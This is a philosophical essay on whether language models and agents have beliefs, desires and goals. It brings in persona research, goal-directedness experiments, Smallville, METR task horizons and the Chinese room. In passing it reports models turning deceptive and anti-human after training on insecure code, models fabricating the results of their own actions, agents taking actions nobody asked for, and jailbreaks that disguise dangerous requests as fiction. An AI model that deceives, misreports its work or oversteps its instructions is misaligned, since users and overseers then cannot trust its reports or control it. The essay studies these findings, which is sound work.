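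In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues similarly proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. In a game of twenty questions, one of their examples, a person who says she is thinking of an object has normally settled on one, but a model may not have. If the user asks the model to regenerate the reply that reveals the object, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan therefore describes models as role-playing a distribution of characters at once, rather than one fixed character. An actor who plays Macbeth has her own aims, such as pleasing the audience, but the role-play view doesn't require a performer with such aims behind the chatbot's character.

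In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) argues that there is a performer, with a great many beliefs and only one basic desire. He adopts an interpretationist standard much like Dennett's because he wants to be as generous to the models as possible. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a reader called Sally who wanted to see the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could predict these answers only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

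Frankish sees no grounds for ascribing to a language model the desire to inform, advise or comfort anyone, because people have such desires as social creatures with needs, and a language model has no needs. He proposes instead that it wants to play the *chat game*, a one-player game in which the aim is to give replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. It may have other desires, but only to give the particular replies the game requires. On this view, a chatbot never asserts or recommends anything, because it only makes moves in the game. Frankish assumes that the agent is a physical copy of the model running on a server, though he allows that there may be a case for identifying it with the activity in a single chat.

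Frankish's argument can't rest only on needs, because he also thinks a chess computer wants to play chess, and it has no needs either. It depends mostly on his claim that a single desire, to play the chat game, predicts a model's behaviour as well as a longer list of desires would. That claim is doubtful for conversations in which a model gradually comes to describe itself as conscious without anyone telling it to, since a desire to be cooperative wouldn't obviously lead it to do that. Frankish ascribes more desires to people because their speech is part of a much wider pattern of behaviour. A language agent that edits files and runs programs also does more than talk, so a desire to play the chat game explains less of what it does.

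### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks language models are *cultural technologies*, like writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what other people have learned, and that it is a mistake to look for an agent in them. Henry Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues developed this view in 2025 and also compared large models to markets and bureaucracies. On their account, the only agents involved are the people who produced the text and the people who use the model.

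A library contains only what people have put in it, whereas a language model writes new sentences. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2024 that this difference need not refute the view, because a new sentence can inherit its meaning from how people have used its words before. They thought new names were a more serious problem. Suppose a user describes a stain on her ceiling, and the model starts calling it "Gerald" and says that Gerald probably comes from a leaking pipe. The name seems to refer to the stain, but nobody has used it for that stain before, so it can't inherit its reference from earlier use. When a person invents a name, her intentions can explain what it refers to. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some outputs can be meaningful only if language models are genuine speakers.

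Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would deny that the name refers to anything. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. A less drastic defence of the library view is that the user makes "Gerald" refer to her stain when she accepts the name. This explanation is harder to apply when a language agent invents a name for a file and uses it for hours before any person reads it. But an online shop's software also assigns each order a new number, which refers to the order although nobody chose the number. We explain this by the intentions of the people who designed the numbering system. New names are therefore a problem for the library view, but they are not strong evidence that a model has intentions of its own.

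### The Assistant as a character

The character that a post-trained model plays by default is harder to dismiss as fleeting. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something roughly like a character in a story the model generates. Anthropic's short introduction to the idea, *Persona selection model*, adds that developers do not have to work to make an assistant behave like a human, because this seems to be the default.

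On this account, the Assistant is the best candidate for an agent, but *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether there are other sources of agency outside it. If there are none, understanding the Assistant's character would tell us what the system is trying to do. Otherwise, the model would be more like an actor who has her own plans, separate from those of the character she plays.

Some evidence for the account comes from a study in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then often gave deceptive or anti-human answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It is more plausible that the training moved the model towards the kind of character who would write harmful code, and who would also give such answers, than that the examples taught it all those answers.

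Beckmann and Butlin also discuss a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each role. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles, although its activations had about 4,000 dimensions. In the other two, the figures were 8 and 19. In all three, the most important dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the Assistant, to roles like ghost and demon. A long conversation about a model's own experience could gradually move it away from the Assistant's end, until it claimed to be conscious. When the researchers limited how far its activations could move in that direction, the claims disappeared.

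Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation of this kind. While a model generates text, it stores some results of its earlier processing, which attention uses at later positions. They shifted these stored results along the dimension that marks the Assistant, at the positions of the model's earlier replies, and left the text unchanged. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a language model every time with it. The character therefore depended on the model's internal states and not only on the words of the conversation, though this is a preliminary result from one model.

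### Which thing would be the agent?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers does not assume that the models have minds. He calls the things we talk to *quasi-agents*, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as believing something, whether or not it really believes it. The quasi-agent could still be any of several things.

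| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network with its fixed weights | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones |
| Hardware instance | A machine that runs the model | One conversation may use several machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | If the service switches models, one conversation contains several instances |
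| Thread | The sequence of virtual instances that continue one conversation | A new model doesn't inherit the old one's internal states |
| Character in a conversation | The part of a virtual instance in which one character is active | A new character still has access to what the old one thought and planned |

Chalmers prefers threads. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online forum post, describes how he compares a thread to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world run the cart, but we still treat it as one cart.

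Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a chatbot may involve a separate agent. If a model writes poetry one day and plays chess the next, there would be two agents, and the chess player would want to win and have no interest in poetry. This is meant to explain how there could be beliefs and desires even though small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Their alternative is that the model itself is the agent, with one stable goal in all its conversations, such as pleasing the user, and that it doesn't always say what it believes. So we sometimes have to ask what goals best explain the behaviour before we can decide which thing is the agent.

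The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no agent lasts even for a whole conversation. He thinks too little connects the model's run for one token with its run for the next, because the two share only the transcript and the weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries much information forward. In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, predicting the next token after 100 earlier ones draws on 64,000 connections, each carrying a list of 128 numbers. Some of this information seems to represent plans. When Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If another model took over halfway through, it would receive the words written so far but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit". This is a good reason to prefer virtual instances to threads.

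It is a weaker reply to Birch, because a service often deletes the stored results and recomputes them from the transcript when it moves a conversation to another machine. If the same model recomputes them, its internal states are nearly the same, so the transcript and the weights are enough to restore the connection. But in the experiment with the "ghost in the machine", changing the stored results changed later replies while the transcript stayed the same, which shows that the stored results themselves affect those replies.

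Beckmann and Butlin think that characters are also serious candidates for being agents. On one version of this view, a new agent begins when a conversation shifts from the Assistant to a very different character. This shift resembles the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually treat him as one person who changed. He kept his memories, and a new character similarly has access to the states the old one formed.

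On another version, the agent is the set of mechanisms in the model that are active whenever a particular character speaks, so all conversations with the Assistant involve the same agent. This version does not easily meet Shea's requirement that agents have some unity of purpose. The Assistant may help a seller get the highest price for her house in one conversation while it helps the buyer get the lowest price in another, and nothing reconciles the two aims. It seems more natural to say that there are two agents with the same character, just as two estate agents might have the same training.

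### Is a simulated agent an agent?

Someone might object that a character can't be an agent because characters are fictional. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, uses make-believe to explain our dealings with chatbots. But a chatbot's character differs importantly from an ordinary fictional one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out that Frodo himself has no effect on us, since Tolkien's story is what moves us, whereas a chatbot responds to the particular words we type.

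A functionalist can go further and argue that a simulation of a person would itself have beliefs and desires if it reproduced all the causal relations among that person's beliefs, desires and actions. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a program that simulates someone adding 7 and 5 does arrive at 12. Beliefs and desires may be more like sums than storms if they are states with certain causal roles, because the simulation would contain states with those roles.

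The difficulty is showing that language models simulate people in enough detail. To predict what someone will say, a model needs to capture only the features of her mind that affect her words, and it may capture those crudely. It might represent a character's hunger as a pattern that makes her more likely to mention food, with nothing that corresponds to hunger's other effects. The evidence suggests that models simulate some characters much more deeply than others. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models convincingly impersonated historical figures while the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Training that produced a broadly malicious character changed those representations much more. In a study by Gilg and colleagues, a pattern that usually marked the tasks the Assistant preferred, such as creative writing, instead marked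 writing a phishing email when the malicious character was active. This is closer to what we would expect if the character had preferences of its own.

To count as a desire, a representation of someone's desire must also guide action as a desire does. When a model represents where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, this helps it answer a question about him, but it doesn't make anyone go and look for the chocolate. When the model speaks *as* a character, however, its representation of what the character wants helps determine what the system does. In a language agent, the character's words can delete a file or send an email. A novelist's representation of her villain's desire for revenge doesn't control her conduct in this way, because she uses it to serve her own aims. So the comparison with a novelist supports the sceptic only if a model has aims beyond those of its characters, or if something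 other than a character's desires determines what it writes.

A base model produces likely continuations, whether or not they get a character what he wants. If a story introduces a clumsy burglar who wants to open a safe, a good predictor will have him fail, even if it could have written a way for him to succeed. The model writes both the burglar's attempt and what happens to the safe, so he never has to overcome an obstacle outside the text. A language agent does face such obstacles, because when it runs a program, the computer determines the result. Post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks also favours words that bring about the outcome over words that merely suit a character who wants it.

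## Do language models and the systems built on them pursue goals?

Much of pursuing a goal consists of doing one thing for the sake of another, as when someone sends invitations two weeks ahead so that a party can happen. Butlin's criterion for agency is whether a system has learned to do this. Base models, chatbots and language agents differ considerably in this respect, mainly because they learn from different kinds of feedback.

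### Prediction has no consequences

Suppose a base model's training text contains the sentence "The burglar reached for the safe". After the first five words, the model gives most of the probability to "door". Training penalises this prediction and adjusts the model's weights, but the next word the model receives is "safe" whatever it predicted. Butlin makes this point about AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, arguing that its outputs can't be means to anything because they have no effect on its later inputs. Even if they had one, AlexNet's learning method wouldn't take it into account, because it only compares each output with the correct one.

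*instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts predictors with game-playing programs. A program that must make thousands of moves before it earns any reward has to learn a policy made up almost entirely of intermediate steps, whereas a predictor that is scored immediately takes no intermediate steps in the outside world.

Saying that a base model has the goal of predicting text accurately adds little to saying that it predicts text well. A system with that goal would have a reason to make its own writing easy to predict, for example by repeating the same sentence. Training never rewards this, because the training text already exists.

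A predictor may still need to look ahead *inside* the network. For example, Claude represented "rabbit" before it began the line that would end with that word. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also intervened on such representations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led to "green". So the planned word affected the words before it, as we would expect if Claude chose those words partly to reach it.

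This is good evidence of planning, but the model didn't need training by reward to learn it. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so a model that predicts poems well has to guess the rhyme in advance. The plan also ends with the line and concerns only the text.

Prediction can produce something closer to goal pursuit if someone asks the model which action is associated with success. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, another forum post, claims that it is quite easy to train and run a language model as an agent for a specific task. It also claims that the resulting agents are *evidential decision theorists*, meaning they prefer the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not it would cause one.

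A predictor could easily end up choosing this way. Suppose a model has learned from hospital records, and someone asks it to fill in the treatment for a patient who recovered fully. Most patients who go home after one day weren't very ill, so the model may predict an early discharge, although sending a very sick patient home would not cure her. A system that tried the discharge and received a low reward would learn to avoid it.

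### What reward adds

A reward measures how well things went without saying what the right output would have been. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each state *s* and action *a*, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking that action. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

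*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new state, and *a*′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose one move scores 2 points and leads to no further points. Another scores nothing but leads to a state where the best move is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the second move's estimate starts at zero, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Repeated adjustments bring the estimate up to 9, and the program learns to choose the second move over the first. A move that leads to the state where the program faces this choice can then acquire a value of 8.1. Earlier moves gain value in the same way, so the program makes them because of what they lead to.

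Developers usually use other algorithms to train language models by reward, but these also credit earlier outputs for later results. The model writes a whole reply, the reply receives a score, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable. If replies that begin with a plan tend to reach the right answer, the model becomes more likely to begin with a plan.

Butlin applied his criterion to particular systems in a 2024 paper, which *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarises. He regards chatbots without fine-tuning as borderline cases because they can learn from the conversation, but this learning may not be systematic enough to make them better at achieving goals. He counts chatbots trained on human ratings as agents because their training makes them sensitive to what each token contributes to a reply. He qualifies this verdict because the training is based on scores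 for responses to single prompts, not whole conversations.

A chatbot trained like this is not rewarded for asking a question that helps only after the user has answered it. This fits findings by Hong and others in 2023 that models did not optimise for the outcome of a conversation over several turns and failed to ask clarifying questions. The qualification matters less for newer models, because developers now also reward them for completing many-step tasks with tools.

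### How hard do models try?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*c] − E[*R*₀])

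*R* is the result the model achieves, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*c is the best result achievable with the model's abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Unlike the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, this one doesn't penalise a system for having limited abilities.

In one task, the model had to pick two blocks from a set to build the tallest possible tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10 per cent each time. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower averaging 15 centimetres. With three blocks to choose from, a model that knew their exact heights would average 16.25. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16 but actually averages 15.75. It gains 0.75 centimetres over random choice,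 when its measuring ability allows a gain of 1, so its score is 0.75.

To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first had it find the height of one block as a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Even five blocks can be split in only 15 ways, so this mostly tested whether the model would actually compare them. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.

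The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be uncertain. The models often took too few measurements, even though most were reasonably good at estimating a height when that was their only task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

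Everitt and colleagues describe this as unwillingness, but a model may also be unable to keep track of several subtasks at once, which tests of each subtask alone would not detect. They found, though, that the effect differed from the general decline in performance as a text grows longer. People also make less than a full effort on things they want to do, so a score below 1 doesn't show that a model has no goal. The models tested are well over a year old, and the study excluded models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the results of their own actions.

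### Preferences on a questionnaire

The tower tests supply the goal. To find out whether models have preferences of their own, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked them to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words. They then looked for a single scale of utility that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is:

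Φ((μ*A* − μ*B*) / √(σ*A*² + σ*B*²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If *A* is one unit better than *B* on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *A* about 84 per cent of the time. A model that preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* would not fit any utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of larger, more capable models fitted such a scale better and contained fewer of these cycles. They concluded that coherent systems of value emerge as models grow.

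That conclusion seems too strong. Human writing contains much agreement about which things are better than others, and a better predictor should reproduce that agreement more consistently, just as it does with facts. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of what someone will do.

Wording is another problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the apparent preferences of leading models varied considerably with the format of the questions. Rewording also changes people's answers. They often accept a medical programme described by how many people it saves but reject the same programme described by how many die. But some human preferences survive rewording, such as a parent's concern for her child. The preferences that matter for agency are those that survive rewording and guide action, so a study needs to test for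 both.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent's actions and its internal activations together. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes. The agent chose the best move less often on larger and more crowded maps. Rotating a map, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the agent was responding to the task rather than to quirks of particular layouts.

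In one version, a locked door blocked the route, and the agent first had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent on the same map without a key.

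The second version resembles the experiment in which psychologists make a rat's food unpleasant and see whether the rat keeps pressing the lever for it. An agent acting only from habit would have kept fetching the key. This one mostly stopped, so it was sensitive to whether the key was useful. It still sometimes fetched the key, perhaps because keys in stories and games are nearly always worth having.

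The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations before and after it reasoned about a move. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a coarse map of the agent's approximate position and the goal's location. The agent's moves broadly fitted the map. After reasoning, the activations contained less information about the surroundings and more about the next move. A simple weighted sum of the activations did not recover the map, so the more complex probes may have computed part of it themselves.

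In philosophical terms, the map resembles a belief and the plan resembles an intention. The desire is harder to find, because a system could record where the goal square is while wanting to avoid it or having no interest in it. To identify a state that works as a desire, a researcher would have to change that state, leave the map unchanged, and see whether the agent headed somewhere else.

This world was also easy because the agent could always see all of it. Arghal and colleagues chose a fully visible grid partly because language agents, including those built on leading models, do poorly when they can see only part of a grid, and often retrace their steps for no reason.

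### A party in Smallville

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues created a virtual town called Smallville, with 25 characters. Each character is a language agent with a short biography, and a program stores the character's observations as sentences in a file. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the important ones, and writes a plan for the day. The program carries out the plan and revises it when something unexpected happens.

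One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that this agent has beliefs and desires on most theories of what those are:

| Theory | What it requires | Does the party planner qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act | Acting in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true | Yes |
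| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of beliefs and desires | Yes, since little else unifies its conversations |
| Fodor's representationalism | States with content that cause behaviour and mostly follow everyday psychology | Yes, the sentences in its memory |
| Lewis's functionalism | States that play the roles everyday psychology describes | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that play the roles found in a scientific theory of human cognition | Perhaps not |
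| Dispositions that include conscious experience | The above, plus suitable experiences | A borderline case if it has none |
| Hedonic theory of desire | Being disposed to feel pleasure when the desire seems satisfied | No desires if it cannot feel pleasure |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the planner's language of thought is English. Anyone can therefore open the file and read the planner's goals, whereas Fodor's language of thought was hidden in the brain.

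If the sentence in the file is a desire, though, it is one because of how the language model and the program respond to it. Its English wording alone doesn't give it its content. A programmer could add a step that stores the opposite of every goal and reverses it again when the file is read. The file would then contain a sentence saying that the character wants no party, but the character would go on inviting people. A functionalist should say that the character still wants the party, because the stored sentence still plays the same role.

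Butlin accepts that Smallville's characters are agents, because their memories and reflections help them learn which actions serve their goals. He is even more confident about Reflexion, a type of language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the lessons when it tries again. He also grants that these systems are in one respect closer than animals to having desires, because they represent their goals explicitly, while an animal's goals may be only implicit in what rewards it.

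But he denies that they have desires, because of the two conditions he adds for desire. A useless action may not count as a failure in Smallville, because a language model selects the actions and its original function was to predict text. If GPT-3.5 generates a likely but useless next step for the party planner, it may have performed that function. Butlin says it is an empirical question whether training has also given the model the function of choosing useful actions. Nothing makes the characters' goals fit together either, because the designers wrote the goals, and the characters reflect on their memories but not on whether to keep their goals.

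The condition about function is easier for newer agents to meet. On Butlin's account of functions, training that rewards a model for finishing tasks gives it the function of choosing actions that help finish them.

The coherence condition remains difficult. The usual reply is that it describes typical human desires rather than desire in general. A newborn's hunger, for example, seems to be a desire even though she has never had to reconcile it with anything. Butlin could answer that the same reward system shapes her hunger and her later desires, since a common reward signal is among the processes he has in mind. On that reading, the general tendencies a model acquires in post-training, such as helpfulness, might qualify as desires more easily than a goal someone typed into a file.

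In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded more cautiously that the leading language models were not yet agents. They added that researchers might create one by combining the design of Smallville's characters with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

### Working for hours

Success is easy in Smallville because the same language model generates the replies of everyone the planner invites. Newer language agents face a stricter test because they write software, which has to run. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break an objective into subgoals, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. These agents often write a list of steps and then follow it. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and intentions about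 what to do next.

The research organisation METR measures the length of such tasks by the time skilled people take to complete them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) estimates that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimate is about three and a half minutes. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

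Someone who works for two days on a program has to remember what it is for, notice when a shortcut would defeat that purpose, and recover from mistakes. An agent that completes the same task must do something equivalent. Its success is stronger evidence of goal pursuit than the party example, though the evidence comes from tasks with clear criteria for success.

### Whose goals are they?

Goldstein and Levinstein still think it is an open question whether language agents have desires. They doubt it partly because users set the goals. If an agent tries to make a program work because a user asked it to, perhaps the desire is really the user's.

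Under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Reality Requirement*, something lacks mental states of its own if explaining anything it does requires appealing to someone else's beliefs and desires about its behavior. A marionette fails because each movement of its arm depends on what the puppeteer wants the arm to do. A language agent writing a program passes because the user wants a working program but has no views about most of the agent's steps, and often couldn't have thought of them. If a performer behind a chatbot's character chose its every word, the character would fail as the marionette does.

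The principle shows that a system can pursue a borrowed goal. But a language agent still differs from an employee, who wants things even when nobody has given her any work. Most language agents do nothing until someone sends them a task. Post-training also makes them decline some requests and do things in certain ways, so they don't simply adopt whatever the user wants. In 2026, agents under test took actions that nobody had asked for. Such actions may still be means to an assigned goal, so they don't prove that the agents have independent aims, but they do show that an instruction doesn't determine everything an agent will do.

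### Starting from a blank page

Goldstein and Levinstein also doubt that an agent can build up a lasting set of beliefs, because each session begins without memory of earlier ones. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues more broadly that weaknesses in language agents undermine their identity, continuity and consistency, and so the case for calling them agents. It proposes measuring these properties before, during and after deployment.

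Newer systems weaken this doubt more than any other, because many agents now keep notes from one session to the next, as Smallville's characters already did. It was never a strong objection to ascribing *desires*, since someone with severe amnesia still likes the music she always liked. Similarly, a model's general tendencies are in its weights, which are the same in every session even if it doesn't remember the last one.

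### A patchwork of tendencies

An agent's behaviour depends on its original training text, its post-training, the operator's instructions and the user's request, and these can conflict. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to promote extended warranties, and a customer asks whether she needs one. Post-training may push the chatbot towards an honest "no" and the shop's instructions towards a sale. If the reply depends on how she happens to phrase the question, it is hard to say which goal the chatbot is pursuing. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, would ask for a mechanism that settles such conflicts consistently. Developers train models to rank instructions from different sources, which is a mechanism of this kind, but how consistently it works is an empirical question.

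Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others point out that a small change in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviours as different means to one end. Treating each conversation as a separate agent deals with differences between conversations, but it helps less when a minor rewording within the same task changes the result.

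Their other explanation is that the model always wants to please the user. That goal can explain why rewording a request changes the model's behaviour only if the rewording also changes what would please the user. When two wordings ask for the same thing and the model treats them differently, this explanation predicts the wrong result.

Goldstein and Levinstein find some encouragement in experiments with economic games, which they suggest show that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and others found that GPT-3 offered more if it had earlier played the receiver, and that GPT-4 demanded less as the receiver if it had earlier made the offers. These results could equally be examples of instability, since having played the other role doesn't change what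 a given offer is worth. But people might also be more generous after playing the other role, so the experiments don't settle which reading is right. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call for tests of whether models' strategies in games stay the same when the prompt changes.

### Shallow alignment

Raphaël Millière's 2025 paper *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* gives a reason to expect such instability. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict. An attacker can exploit a conflict by disguising a dangerous request, for example as a scene for a novel, so that refusing seems unhelpful. A person can notice that she is being manipulated and think about which norm matters more. Millière argues that post-training gives models only shallow behavioural dispositions, which depend on the wording of the prompt, and no real capacity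 to deliberate about norms.

Millière thinks that models that write out their reasoning have not solved the problem, because they too remain open to manipulation. These models can check a suspicious request before answering it, and longer reasoning gives them more opportunity to detect a conflict. But if an attacker can also influence the reasoning, the extra length may only produce a longer argument for the wrong answer.

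Even if Millière is right, his argument counts against stable values more than against goals. An agent might keep to the goal of finishing a program through hours of failed tests, yet give up its rule against writing harmful code after one well-phrased paragraph. Success on longer tasks shows that agents have become better at keeping to their goals, but it doesn't show that their values have become more stable.

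## Is the right functional organisation enough for genuine agency?

Someone could accept all the evidence about what language models represent and how language agents pursue their tasks, and still deny that any of them is an agent. The evidence concerns the roles that internal states play, so it supports a conclusion about agency only if playing the right roles is enough for agency, which is the first premise of the argument. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) grant that it is hard to deny agency to systems like ChatGPT on a computational and representational view of the mind. On that view, someone who reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella is drawing an inference from representations, and a model can draw the same inference from the same forecast. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that these systems are agents because they reject the view, for reasons drawn from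 biology. The best-known objection to the view, Searle's Chinese room argument, starts from a computer program that answers questions about stories set in restaurants.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although the story doesn't mention this, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, calls this position "strong AI" and tests it by imagining that he does the program's work himself.

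Searle imagines that he is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. He is given a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with rules for sending certain symbols back. All the rules identify symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he sends back answers. If the rules are good enough, these answers are as good as a native speaker's, and to the people outside they look as competent as the answers he gives about stories in English. But he understands the English stories and has no idea what the Chinese symbols mean.

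The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's Chinese room argument is an objection to any view on which the right computation is enough for a mind. He denies that anything thinks *just because* it runs a certain program. A program manipulates symbols by their shapes, and in his view no amount of this produces meaning. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think too.

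The most common answer, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

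This answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them. David Cole goes further, with an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a *virtual mind reply*. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle, and his memories and opinions don't influence them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, whose beliefs come from the program. The same program might also answer in Korean as a person with different memories who denies knowing any Chinese. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker couldn't both be the man in the room. People who think the agent is a chatbot's character, rather than the network that produces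 it, rely on a similar distinction.

Cole's reply shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out a second mind in the room that understands it, but it doesn't show that such a mind exists. Searle complains that his opponents' only reason to believe in this second mind is that the room passes the Turing test. That is unfair to functionalists who also require the right internal organisation, but they can't use the thought experiment to show that this organisation is enough.

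Our intuitions about the Chinese room may also be less reliable than they seem. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to read a 1,750-token essay and write a 250-token summary. A person who took ten seconds over each operation and worked 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years. Searle could reply that he still wouldn't understand Chinese after all that time. But the man with the rulebook seems to be the only thing in the room that could understand Chinese partly because we imagine so little else happening there.

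According to the *robot reply*, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols could connect with real hamburgers, and this would also deal with Harnad's grounding problem. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He adds that supporters of the reply concede his main point, because they require causal relations with the world as well as a program.

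A functionalist can accept that concession. The role of a belief includes what causes it and what it makes the system do, and for a robot these causes and effects extend into the world. What the man inside knows is still a poor test of whether the whole system understands. But the concession weakens the case for models that receive only text, because their connections with hamburgers are much less direct than a robot's.

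### Original and derived intentionality

The word "rain" on a page is about rain only because people use it that way, so philosophers say it has *derived* intentionality. A person's belief that it is raining seems to be about rain whether or not anybody interprets it, so they say it has *original* or *intrinsic* intentionality. Searle thinks that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. If he is right, a goal stored in a language agent's memory has only derived intentionality, like the words on a shopping list, and is not a desire.

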